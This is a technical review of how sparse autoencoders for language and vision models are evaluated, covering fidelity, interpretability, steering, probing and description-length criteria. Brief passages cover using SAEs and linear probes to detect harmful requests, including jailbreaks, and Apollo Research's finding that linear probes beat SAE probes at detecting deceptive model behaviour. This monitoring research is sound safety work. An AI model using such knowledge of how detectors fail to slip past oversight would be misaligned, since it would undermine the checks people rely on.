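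A dictionary this large can do about that well on pure noise. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries. Of 73,728 random directions in that space, the 160 that best match a given vector have an average squared cosine of about 0.004 with it. Adding these directions together, each weighted by its cosine with the vector, and scaling the sum for the best fit reproduces about 41% of the vector's squared length. Real activations are not noise, so the closeness to 43% may be partly luck. But the calculation suggests that zero is the wrong baseline for FVE when an SAE has many latents, and that training accounts for roughly half of the trained SAE's score.

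### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder is the more surprising baseline because it loses only about 7 percentage points of variance explained and matches the trained SAE on RAVEL. Korznikov's team argue that its directions can't represent the model's features. They calculate a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within reach of any of the 73,728 random starting points.

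This calculation concerns an exact match, and a latent can be useful without one. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37°. If $w$ is the starting direction and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, both of length one, the limit permits

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,f$$

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Every latent can therefore learn to point substantially toward any feature. If six latents do this for the same feature, their random parts partly cancel, and their average has a similarity of 0.88 with the feature. No one has shown that soft-frozen SAEs work like this, but it would explain how they reconstruct so well.

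The researchers also tried stricter limits.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest turn | Variance explained | Sparse probing, k = 1 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

They stress that probing and RAVEL scores fall little as the limit tightens. But turning the directions by just 18° raises variance explained from the frozen decoder's 43% to 69%. Training within the limit therefore matters a great deal, so the soft-frozen decoder is better described as a constrained SAE than as a random one.

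Korznikov and colleagues observed that a JumpReLU SAE trained in the ordinary way explained 80% of the variance after only 5% of its training, when most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. By the end of training, it explained 86%. An SAE can thus reach most of its final FVE before its directions have moved far, and later changes to them add only a few percentage points.

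### Which scores the random parts lower

"Match" is also too strong a word for the results on latent quality. Korznikov's team made 30 comparisons between trained and frozen SAEs, covering two designs, five frozen versions and three layers across two models. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30. They scored significantly higher on single-latent sparse probing in 21 comparisons and on RAVEL in 20. Each version had only three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two versions perform equally.

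Some of the apparent ties are also uninformative. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version, including the trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on RAVEL, which is about what an edit that changes nothing would score. In layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.72, clearly better than the frozen decoder's 0.55.

Sparse probing is less sensitive to random components. At k = 5, the frozen encoder scored 0.73, close to the 0.74 that Chanin found for an SAE with entirely random weights on a reduced version of the benchmark. With 0.74 as the baseline instead of 0.5, the trained SAE gains about 0.12 and the frozen decoder about 0.07. At k = 1, the frozen decoder's score is even closer to the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, for almost any concept, some of the tens of thousands of latents will track it by chance.

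Automated interpretability scores depend on which part of the SAE is random. The researchers scored 200 latents per SAE on passages of which half activated the latent, so guessing would give 0.5. The soft-frozen SAE scored almost as well as the trained one, and its latents included one for words that express kindness. The score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder lowered scores much more. Only about 30% of those latents scored above 0.7, although that is still a fair number for an untrained encoder.

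Variance explained separated trained from frozen SAEs more reliably than the other measures in the table, but in tests with planted features it did not show whether an SAE had found them. An SAE that scores higher than the frozen versions on variance explained has learned something about the activations, but it may not have learned the right directions.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three frozen versions alongside any new design, using several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

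### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, rather than randomising the SAE itself. They found that automated interpretability scores and other quality measures were broadly similar to those for trained models.

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the text. Each token enters the network as its own vector, and the layers mix in information from its neighbours. An SAE can therefore learn latents that fire on particular words, and these are easy to describe. A good interpretability score shows that a latent tracks a pattern in the input, but not whether the model learned that pattern or uses it.

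Karvonen and colleagues followed this up in SAEBench by comparing SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy. The SAEs on the trained model generally scored significantly higher, except on TPP. This suggests that a broader set of tests can distinguish the two cases even if automated interpretability alone struggles to. But the researchers warn against relying on the comparison, because they designed most of their measures to compare different SAEs on the same model. The classifiers behind TPP, for example, start from a much lower accuracy on the random model. Some of the higher scores on the trained model may likewise reflect how much information its activations contain rather than how well the SAE separates it.

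In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on about 910,000 CT and MRI images. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on the outputs of three networks: BiomedParse, a model for medical images; DINOv3, a general image model; and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. For each network they tried 32 combinations of width and sparsity. They measured how well the latents identified anatomy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

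| Network | Variance explained | AUC using the SAE | AUC using the original activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | up to about 0.82 | 0.907 |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | up to about 0.85 | 0.912 |
| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 | – |

The SAEs reconstructed the random network's activations about as well as those of the trained networks, and in some settings better than any SAE reconstructed DINOv3's. But the latents learned from the random network were of little use for recognising anatomy. Much of this gap presumably comes from the activations, since an SAE can't supply distinctions that the network hasn't made easy to read. The result is therefore less a test of SAEs than a demonstration that a high FVE doesn't require meaningful features.

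Wesp and colleagues also scored each latent's monosemanticity by whether the ten images that activate it most strongly show the same few organs, then averaged the scores of the ten best latents in each SAE. These averages ranged from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3, from 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse and from 0.038 to 0.202 for the random network. The best SAEs on each trained network scored well above those on the random network, but the weakest BiomedParse SAEs were no better than the weakest SAEs on the random network. A poorly chosen width or sparsity can evidently cancel the benefit of a trained network on this measure.

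Of the two trained networks, SAEs explained more of the variance in BiomedParse's activations, but DINOv3's latents were more monosemantic. A vision-language model picked the right description of a latent from five options for 83 of 100 DINOv3 latents and 70 of 100 BiomedParse latents. The networks have different activations, so their FVEs aren't strictly comparable. Within each network, the sparsest of the top-ranked SAEs had the most monosemantic latents, but Wesp's team ranked it only 11th or 12th of 32 by how much classification accuracy it preserved.

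## Whether either criterion predicts success on practical tasks

A practical task tests an SAE on something people want done anyway, such as making a model write about a chosen subject, recognising harmful requests, or finding problems in a dataset. Researchers can tell whether the SAE succeeds without knowing the model's true features. But they have to compare its result with that of the best simple alternative, because many tasks are easy without an SAE.

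### Telling lost information from badly divided concepts

An SAE can fail at a task because its reconstruction has lost the necessary information, or because the information survives but is badly divided among the latents. Suppose a developer wants to detect harmful requests, and a linear probe, which adds up the entries of an activation with learned weights $w$, does this well on the original activations. The developer then trains the same kind of probe on the SAE's reconstructions. If it does much worse, the SAE has lost information, which is a failure of fidelity. If it does nearly as well, the code must contain the information, because the probe's output on a reconstruction is a weighted sum of the latents' values:

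$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

A probe limited to a few latents could still fail if the concept is spread over hundreds. A high FVE doesn't rule this out, because FVE can be high even when an SAE has recovered few features, as in the synthetic tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. But failure with a few latents doesn't prove that the SAE is flawed. The model may not represent "harmful request" as a single feature, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to detect one.

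Steering separates the two failures in another way. To steer a model with latent $i$, researchers set its value to some high number α while the model writes. A common procedure also adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the reconstruction error cancels out:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i$$

Poor reconstruction can't directly cause poor steering with this method. Steering may instead work poorly because the latent's direction mixes several features, its label is wrong, or the latent tracks something that the model represents but doesn't use. Poor reconstruction matters only if the SAE has no latent for the concept.

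### Whether interpretable SAEs steer better

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

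The score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0, for example when an answer mentions baseball in every line but ignores the question. If all three ratings are at least 1, the score is between 1 and 2.

The baselines included LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, and prompting the model to include the concept. Prompting worked much better than steering with SAEs, and even simple baselines beat the SAEs. Prompting is a demanding baseline because developers train these models to follow prompts.

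In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same scoring to compare SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering five designs (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU), six L0 values from about 50 to 820, and three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B). They computed each SAE's automated interpretability score from 1,000 latents and steered with 100 of those. For each concept, they tried six steering strengths on five instructions, then tested the best strength on five other instructions.

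The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance, measured with Kendall's coefficient, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Kendall's coefficient compares the SAEs in pairs, and this value means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Noise in both scores probably lowers the measured correlation, so the true association may be somewhat stronger. But someone who chose between two of these SAEs by interpretability would still have picked the worse one for steering about a third of the time.

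The correlation was weaker among less sparse SAEs. It was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.35 at 80, 0.18 at 160 and 320, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. Because each group had just 15 SAEs, only the correlation at an L0 of 50 was clearly distinguishable from zero. Gated SAEs were the only design with a negative correlation, which could also be due to chance.

Wang's team suspected that many latents don't affect the model's output, even when their meaning is clear. They therefore selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. An existing criterion, the output score, also selects latents by their effect on the output. The table gives average steering scores on the scale from 0 to 2.

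| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Any score other than 0 is at least 1, so an average of 0.133 means at most 13% of the answers were partly acceptable or better on all three ratings. Selection raised this upper limit to between 29% and 40%. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, although the averages in the table imply about 30%. The larger figure may be an average of the percentage gains of individual SAEs. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so part of the gain may be due to luck.

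After selecting the latents that steer best, one study found a correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and steering gain, and concluded that interpretability is irrelevant or even harmful among those latents. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the gain is measured as a percentage of the SAE's score before selection. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, and one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100%, though the second steers better both before and after. If interpretable SAEs start from higher scores, their percentage gains will tend to be smaller. Interpretability could therefore still predict how well an SAE steers after selection, even though it doesn't predict the percentage gain.

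### Choosing latents with labelled data

A result from May 2026 suggests that AxBench underestimated SAEs because of the latents and labels it used. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to the tags that users attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each latent and tag, they compared the posts on which the latent fired often enough with the posts that carried the tag. Their matching score penalised missed posts and, more heavily, false alarms. After removing rare tags and latents with a low output score, they kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum.

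They steered the chat version of Gemma-2-9B with these latents and chose a separate strength for each one, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several forums, the SAEs scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did better overall, but steering nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's labels, probably because tags such as "baseball" are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The method picks the best-matched latents out of 131,000, so it shows that some of an SAE's latents steer well, not that a typical latent does.

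Within those limits, a close match to a labelled concept seems to be a useful guide to which latents steer well, perhaps a better one than a high automated interpretability score. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents, using their Neuronpedia labels, the results were about as poor as AxBench had found. Latents chosen by the study's method steered better than random ones, even under their old Neuronpedia labels, and even without the filter for effect on output.

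The main SAEs had an L0 of about 10, low enough that feature mixing should be severe, but steering worked about equally well with SAEs that had a higher L0. This is evidence against mixing as the main reason for poor steering, at least among latents that closely match a concept.

### Probing when the data are difficult

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on probing, where they thought SAEs should have an advantage. They trained probes on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, including hard ones such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They didn't expect SAEs to help when data were plentiful and clean, because an SAE loses some information. But when data are scarce or flawed, an ordinary probe can pick up accidental patterns, and they hoped a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would avoid this.

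Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope SAEs. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose values differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, applied to the original activations. To imitate a practitioner's choice, the researchers picked whichever baseline did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They then repeated this with the SAE probes added to the options.

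With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways:

- They reduced the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested on data that differed from the training data, for instance by translating the texts into another language.

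SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. For flipped labels and shifted data, where validation scores are misleading, logistic regression did better than the one SAE probe it was directly compared with.

They also tested how the results depended on the SAE. The table lists their findings alongside the usual effect of each change to the SAE on the other criteria, as measured in SAEBench.

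| Change to the SAE | Fidelity | Automated interpretability | Probing on the 113 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher L0 | Better | Often worse | Better |
| More latents | Better | Generally better | Almost unchanged, slightly worse |
| Newer design | Better at low L0 | About the same | No significant improvement |

Fidelity correctly predicted the effect of L0 on this task, while automated interpretability predicted the opposite. Both criteria predicted the opposite of the effect that width had. The evidence on SAE designs is the most direct, because Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs that Karvonen's team had trained for SAEBench. In their blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about, since two years of better reconstruction had not clearly produced better probes.

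The benefit of a higher L0 fits both explanations of failure, because more active latents preserve more information and reduce mixing. The case of a latent that Claude 3.5 Sonnet described as "mentions of living rooms" points more clearly to the latents as the cause. The latent had an AUC of 0.99 at recognising English sentences containing that phrase, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. It responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. A description written from mostly English text would look accurate and score well, even though the latent represents something narrower than the concept.

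Conversely, another latent recognised Italian places almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". This latent would have received a low automated interpretability score.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar results for a task with a direct safety use. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful requests. Some of these requests included jailbreaks, which are text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for an innocuous task, such as counting its words. The test set used different datasets and included jailbreaks and innocuous tasks that had not appeared in training.

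Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt, and the best single latent did worse. Probes using five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe on prompts like those in training but generalized less well to the new ones. The researchers had expected them to generalize better, because they thought a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

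Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, the test for lost information described above. These probes were generally only slightly worse than probes on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost a little of the relevant information, and most of what remained was spread across multiple latents. This is the most direct evidence that the way an SAE divides concepts can limit it on a task even when its reconstruction is good enough. The result doesn't show whether a better SAE would have had a single latent for harmful intent or whether the model has no such feature, and they consider both possible.

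The SAE's training data also mattered. The original Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, so the researchers continued training them on chats. This significantly improved detection with the best single latent, though the latent still performed worse than the linear probe. In some versions, they first replaced part of the dictionary with new latents. These versions scored lower on automated interpretability than the earlier SAEs for the chat model, but detection still improved. The researchers suggest that the new latents had too little training to be interpretable, while the older latents contributed to the interpretability score without being useful for the task.

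Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority. Other negative findings contributed, including AxBench and an attempt to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model, in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### SAEs for a single domain

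If an SAE has too few latents for everything a model represents, training it on one subject should leave more latents for that subject. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width.

The medical SAEs had an FVE about 15% to 20% higher at every L0, and they recovered more of the model's loss. A linear map predicted less of their remaining error, which suggests they had missed fewer features. Their automated interpretability scores were also higher. Well-described latents in the medical SAE included ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the ear, while those in Gemma Scope included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

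Both criteria improved together here because the researchers changed what the SAE had to represent rather than the balance between fidelity and sparsity. The comparison favours the medical SAEs, since Gemma Scope was built for text of all kinds. The researchers also trained on 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens they had collected, which left little unseen text of the same kind for testing.

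No one yet knows whether these gains help with medical tasks. O'Neill and colleagues write in their discussion that the latents also gave more precise steering, but their main results include no steering experiment. DeepMind's chat SAEs are better evidence that training on relevant text improves performance on a task, but they also show that the improvement may not be enough to beat a linear probe.

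### Whether probing is a fair test

Several researchers doubt that even an ideal SAE would win these comparisons. A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post suggested that an SAE with no reconstruction error and one clear latent for every feature would be extremely valuable for working out how a model computes its answers, but might still lose to an ordinary probe. The reply was that the results do matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering features, but that an SAE could capture the model's own concepts faithfully and still lack the ones people need, which would make it less useful in practice.

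A reader of Smith and colleagues' post pointed out that the model's representation of harmful intent might not match the researchers' labels exactly. If the two agreed in 98% of cases, a latent that captured the model's representation perfectly would be marked wrong on the other 2%, whereas a linear probe could adjust its direction to fit the labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request, because that test wouldn't penalise the SAE for the mismatch.

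Samuel Marks, who has used SAEs to edit classifiers, also objects to treating the probing results as evidence about SAEs in particular. He thinks they test whether a classifier works better on new data when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, which might be false even if an SAE had found every concept. A member of the DeepMind team replied that results slightly below the linear probe's would have been acceptable, but that the gap the team saw suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

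These objections make a lost comparison weaker evidence that a dictionary is bad. They don't help someone who needs a detector now, because the linear probe still works better. They also don't explain why a latent for "living room" doesn't activate on French text.

### Finding problems nobody has labelled

SAEs have done better at discovery, where people don't know in advance what they are looking for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The linear probes also benefited from the correction, so the final scores understate the SAE's contribution.

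Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human-written and AI-written text. A latent that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI-written texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human ones more often ended with a space.

Another of their latents seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and it often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On these sentences, the single latent did better than logistic regression trained on the flawed labels. The two methods had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Still, a latent learned without labels can avoid repeating errors in the labels.

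In both cases, the researchers later found the same problems without an SAE by examining what an ordinary probe responded to. They still think SAEs made the work considerably easier, because Neuronpedia already provides descriptions and examples for each latent. An ordinary probe gives only one direction, so it might hide a problem that is the second or third most important pattern in the data.

Marks thinks SAEs are more useful for removing a known problem when no data isolate it. In the task with biographies of professors and nurses, a person can read descriptions of a classifier's latents and delete the latents about gender, without any examples labelled by gender. However, deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed. In an auditing exercise, another simple baseline, searching the training data by meaning,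 was competitive with SAE-based methods.

An SAE can reveal an unexpected feature only if its dictionary contains that feature and the latent's description is good enough for someone to notice that it is odd. Automated interpretability measures something close to the quality of the description. FVE is a weak guide to whether the dictionary contains the feature, because missing a rare feature hardly changes FVE. The successes so far are individual cases that didn't compare SAEs with different scores, so they don't show whether a higher score on either criterion would lead to more discoveries.

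## How researchers have argued for weighing the criteria

Neither criterion reliably predicts how useful an SAE will be, so researchers disagree about how much each should count. Some prioritize fidelity and some interpretability. Others want many separate measures, or a single measure that favors SAEs that are both accurate and easy to explain.

### Fidelity first

An explanation that omits part of an activation may miss something important. This argument is strongest for circuit analysis, in which researchers trace how features in one layer produce features in later layers and then the model's output. To check such a trace, they can run the model on reconstructions instead of the original activations. If the model then behaves differently, the circuit may describe the model as altered by the reconstructions rather than the original model. Reconstructing several layers at once can make this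 worse, because the errors may build up.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found evidence that reconstruction error can indicate that an SAE is missing concepts. They compared SAEs of different widths on GPT-2 small by moving latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one, which they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the narrower SAE's error, the latent carries information that the SAE lacked, and if the error rises, the latent duplicates information the SAE already had. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they counted a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrower SAE.

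Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in a narrower SAE with 768 latents. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". Where it fired, the narrower SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wider SAE's was 0.29 higher. The 657 latents showed a similar pattern on average. Part of the narrower SAE's error therefore came from concepts it had no latent for, and someone studying those concepts would have been right to prefer the SAE with the better reconstruction.

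A lower error doesn't always come from adding missing concepts. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature toy model, the correct dictionary had a much larger error than one that mixed features when both could use only five latents. Putting fidelity first would therefore mean discarding the correct dictionary, which is the one needed for circuit analysis. Complete fidelity may also be impossible, since Engels and colleagues found that part of the error hardly shrinks as SAEs get wider.

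### Understanding first

An activation is already a perfectly faithful description of itself. People train SAEs because they can't read activations, so a code they can't read either has failed at its purpose, however accurate it is. On this view, fidelity matters only as far as it helps people understand the model.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that understanding also requires independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several latents together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. An SAE with 25,000 latents has more than 300 million pairs of latents, so nobody could learn how each latent's meaning depends on all the others. An ordinary SAE decoder meets the condition for the reconstruction, because each latent adds its own vector. The condition may not hold for the model's behaviour, because later layers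 are nonlinear and the joint effect of two latents can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

The main objection to relying on interpretability alone is that readable descriptions are easy to get if they don't have to be true of the model. A dictionary whose latents each fire on one common word would be easy to describe but would reveal little about the model. Adding more layers to the encoder might produce cleaner concepts, but the encoder could be computing those concepts itself instead of finding them in the model. Even someone who cares only about understanding the model therefore needs a test that ties the description to it, and reconstruction is one such test.

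### Many measures and no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues regard fidelity as necessary but not sufficient. They argue that, because there is no single ideal metric, researchers should measure several properties that SAE users care about and report each separately. They also recommend comparing designs at several L0 values. Many scores change with L0, so a new design could otherwise seem better just because its SAEs have a different number of active latents.

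Practical limits affect which properties researchers can include in a benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues wanted one script to run every test in SAEBench automatically, in no more than one to two hours per SAE. This rules out human raters, so SAEBench uses a language model to judge whether people could understand a latent.

Separate scores also don't always settle which SAE to choose, because one SAE may not beat another on every measure at every L0. In SAEBench, for example, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed better at low L0, but Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption. A weighted total would rank them, but someone would have to choose the weights, and unreliable measures such as SCR and TPP would affect the result.

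Even "necessary" may be too strong, because the toy model's correct dictionary would also fail this test at a low L0. A poor position on the curve is good evidence against an SAE only if L0 is high enough for a correct dictionary to do well.

### The length of an explanation

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose combining the criteria by asking how many bits it would take to send an activation to someone else, within a fixed margin of error. The sender transmits the sparse code and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation. The receiver needs the decoder only once, so with enough data its cost per token is negligible. Each active latent then requires some bits to identify it and some to give its value:

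$$\text{bits per token} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

$D$ is the SAE's width and $B$ is the number of bits for each value. A lower L0 saves bits, but keeping the same error then usually requires a wider SAE, which needs more bits to identify each latent. The best SAE is the one with the minimum description length (MDL), and Ayonrinde and colleagues call it an MDL-SAE.

The paper's example is an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. Identifying a latent takes about 14.6 bits, and the paper allows 7 bits for its value, so the total is 65 × 21.6, or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. The paper also considers a lookup table with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. The same formula gives about 2,006 bits for this table, nearly all of them to identify the latent. The paper gives 13,993, apparently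 because it multiplies by the 7 bits instead of adding them. Both figures are higher than the SAE's, although the lookup table is unbeatable on the sparsity-fidelity curve.

The comparison with the original activation is less convincing. The SAE explains 93% of the variance, while the 5,376 bits describe the activation almost exactly. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair. An ideal code that leaves 7% of the variance unexplained needs, by a standard result in information theory, at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9 bits, per entry. The whole activation would then take about 1,470 bits, close to the SAE's figure. The SAE's figure is an upper bound, so its code may be shorter than that, but the example doesn't show that it is.

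To choose an SAE by this method, researchers fix the largest acceptable error and train SAEs of various widths and L0 values that meet it. They round the latents' values as coarsely as the error limit allows, use how often each value occurs to calculate how many bits the code needs, and pick the SAE with the shortest code. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At the same error, the least sparse SAEs learned small fragments of digits, and the sparsest learned shapes close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest code was between these in sparsity, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

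### When a shorter code avoids splitting and absorption

Description length can also favour a different dictionary from sparsity. Suppose "red" and "triangle" are each present on 20% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents that never fire together: one for red things that aren't triangles, one for triangles that aren't red, and one for red triangles. If strengths don't matter, a latent that fires with probability $p$ costs

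$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input. The table compares the two dictionaries, which reconstruct equally well.

| How often both are present | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 15% (strongly correlated) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 1.18 |

The dictionary with three latents always has the lower L0, but it has the shorter code only when red triangles are common enough to justify a separate latent. Unlike sparsity alone, code length gives a reasonable rule for when an SAE should combine concepts.

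The benefit for absorption depends on how the code works. Suppose 20% of tokens are about animals and a quarter of those are about dogs. With absorption, one latent fires on dogs and the other on all other animals, and encoding them takes H(0.15) + H(0.05), or 0.90 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a code can be shorter if it includes information about dogs only when an animal is present. That takes H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.25), or 0.88 bits.

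An ordinary SAE has no such rule, however. If its "animal" latent also fires on dogs, and the code treats the "animal" and "dog" latents separately, encoding them takes H(0.2) + H(0.05), or 1.01 bits. The dictionary with absorption then has the shorter description, so minimising description length would encourage absorption in an ordinary SAE. The method favours intact general latents only in designs that build in the hierarchy, as Tree SAEs do.

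Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't choose an L0 for an SAE of a given width, because it works only when all the candidates have nearly the same reconstruction error. If the width stays the same, changing L0 changes the error, and the formula gives no way to work out how many bits a given reduction in error is worth. The researcher decides how much fidelity matters beforehand, when setting the error limit.

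A loose limit on error can also lead to the wrong dictionary. In the 50-feature model, the correct dictionary needs more than five active latents to match the error that a mixed one reaches with five, so the formula gives the correct dictionary a longer code at the same width. A limit close to zero should avoid this in the toy model, but SAEs for language models don't get close to zero error.

### Running a model on its explanations

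A short code may still be hard to understand. The explanation reconstruction test of Gao and colleagues comes closer to measuring understanding. They simulated each latent from its description and ran GPT-2 on the result to find out how much of a model's performance would remain if it could use only the parts that people can interpret.

The test penalises a description both for matching the wrong tokens and for missing the right ones. Suppose a latent fires with a value of 4 on 100 tokens, and its description matches 100 tokens, of which only 50 are correct. The simulation gives every match the same value, which Gao and colleagues scale to minimise the squared error. Here the scaled value is 2, the average true value on the matched tokens. The total squared error is then 1,200, compared with 1,600 if the latent were left out. In this simple case, the description removes a share of the error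 equal to its precision times its recall, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The result also depends more on latents that fire often than on rare ones, unlike an average of automated interpretability scores. The test does not count activity that the descriptions can't predict in an SAE's favor, as loss recovered does. Gao and colleagues found that their token patterns explained more of GPT-2 small than pairs of adjacent tokens alone did.

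However, the test favoured wide SAEs with a low L0. These settings tend to produce the most absorption, and a low L0 also encourages mixing. The test can measure how well people predict what latents do, but it doesn't show that the latents match the model's own features.

### Training explanations to reconstruct activations

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers combined reconstruction and readable explanations during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which replaces the sparse code with ordinary text. One language model receives an activation and writes a text of fewer than 500 tokens about it. A second language model receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training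 rewards them for reducing the squared error. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the second model is used because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check an explanation directly.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in early experiments some NLAs drifted into garbled text while their FVE increased. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalised the writing model for drifting too far. Further training raised FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. They scaled all activations to length one, so these values aren't directly comparable with those of most SAEs.

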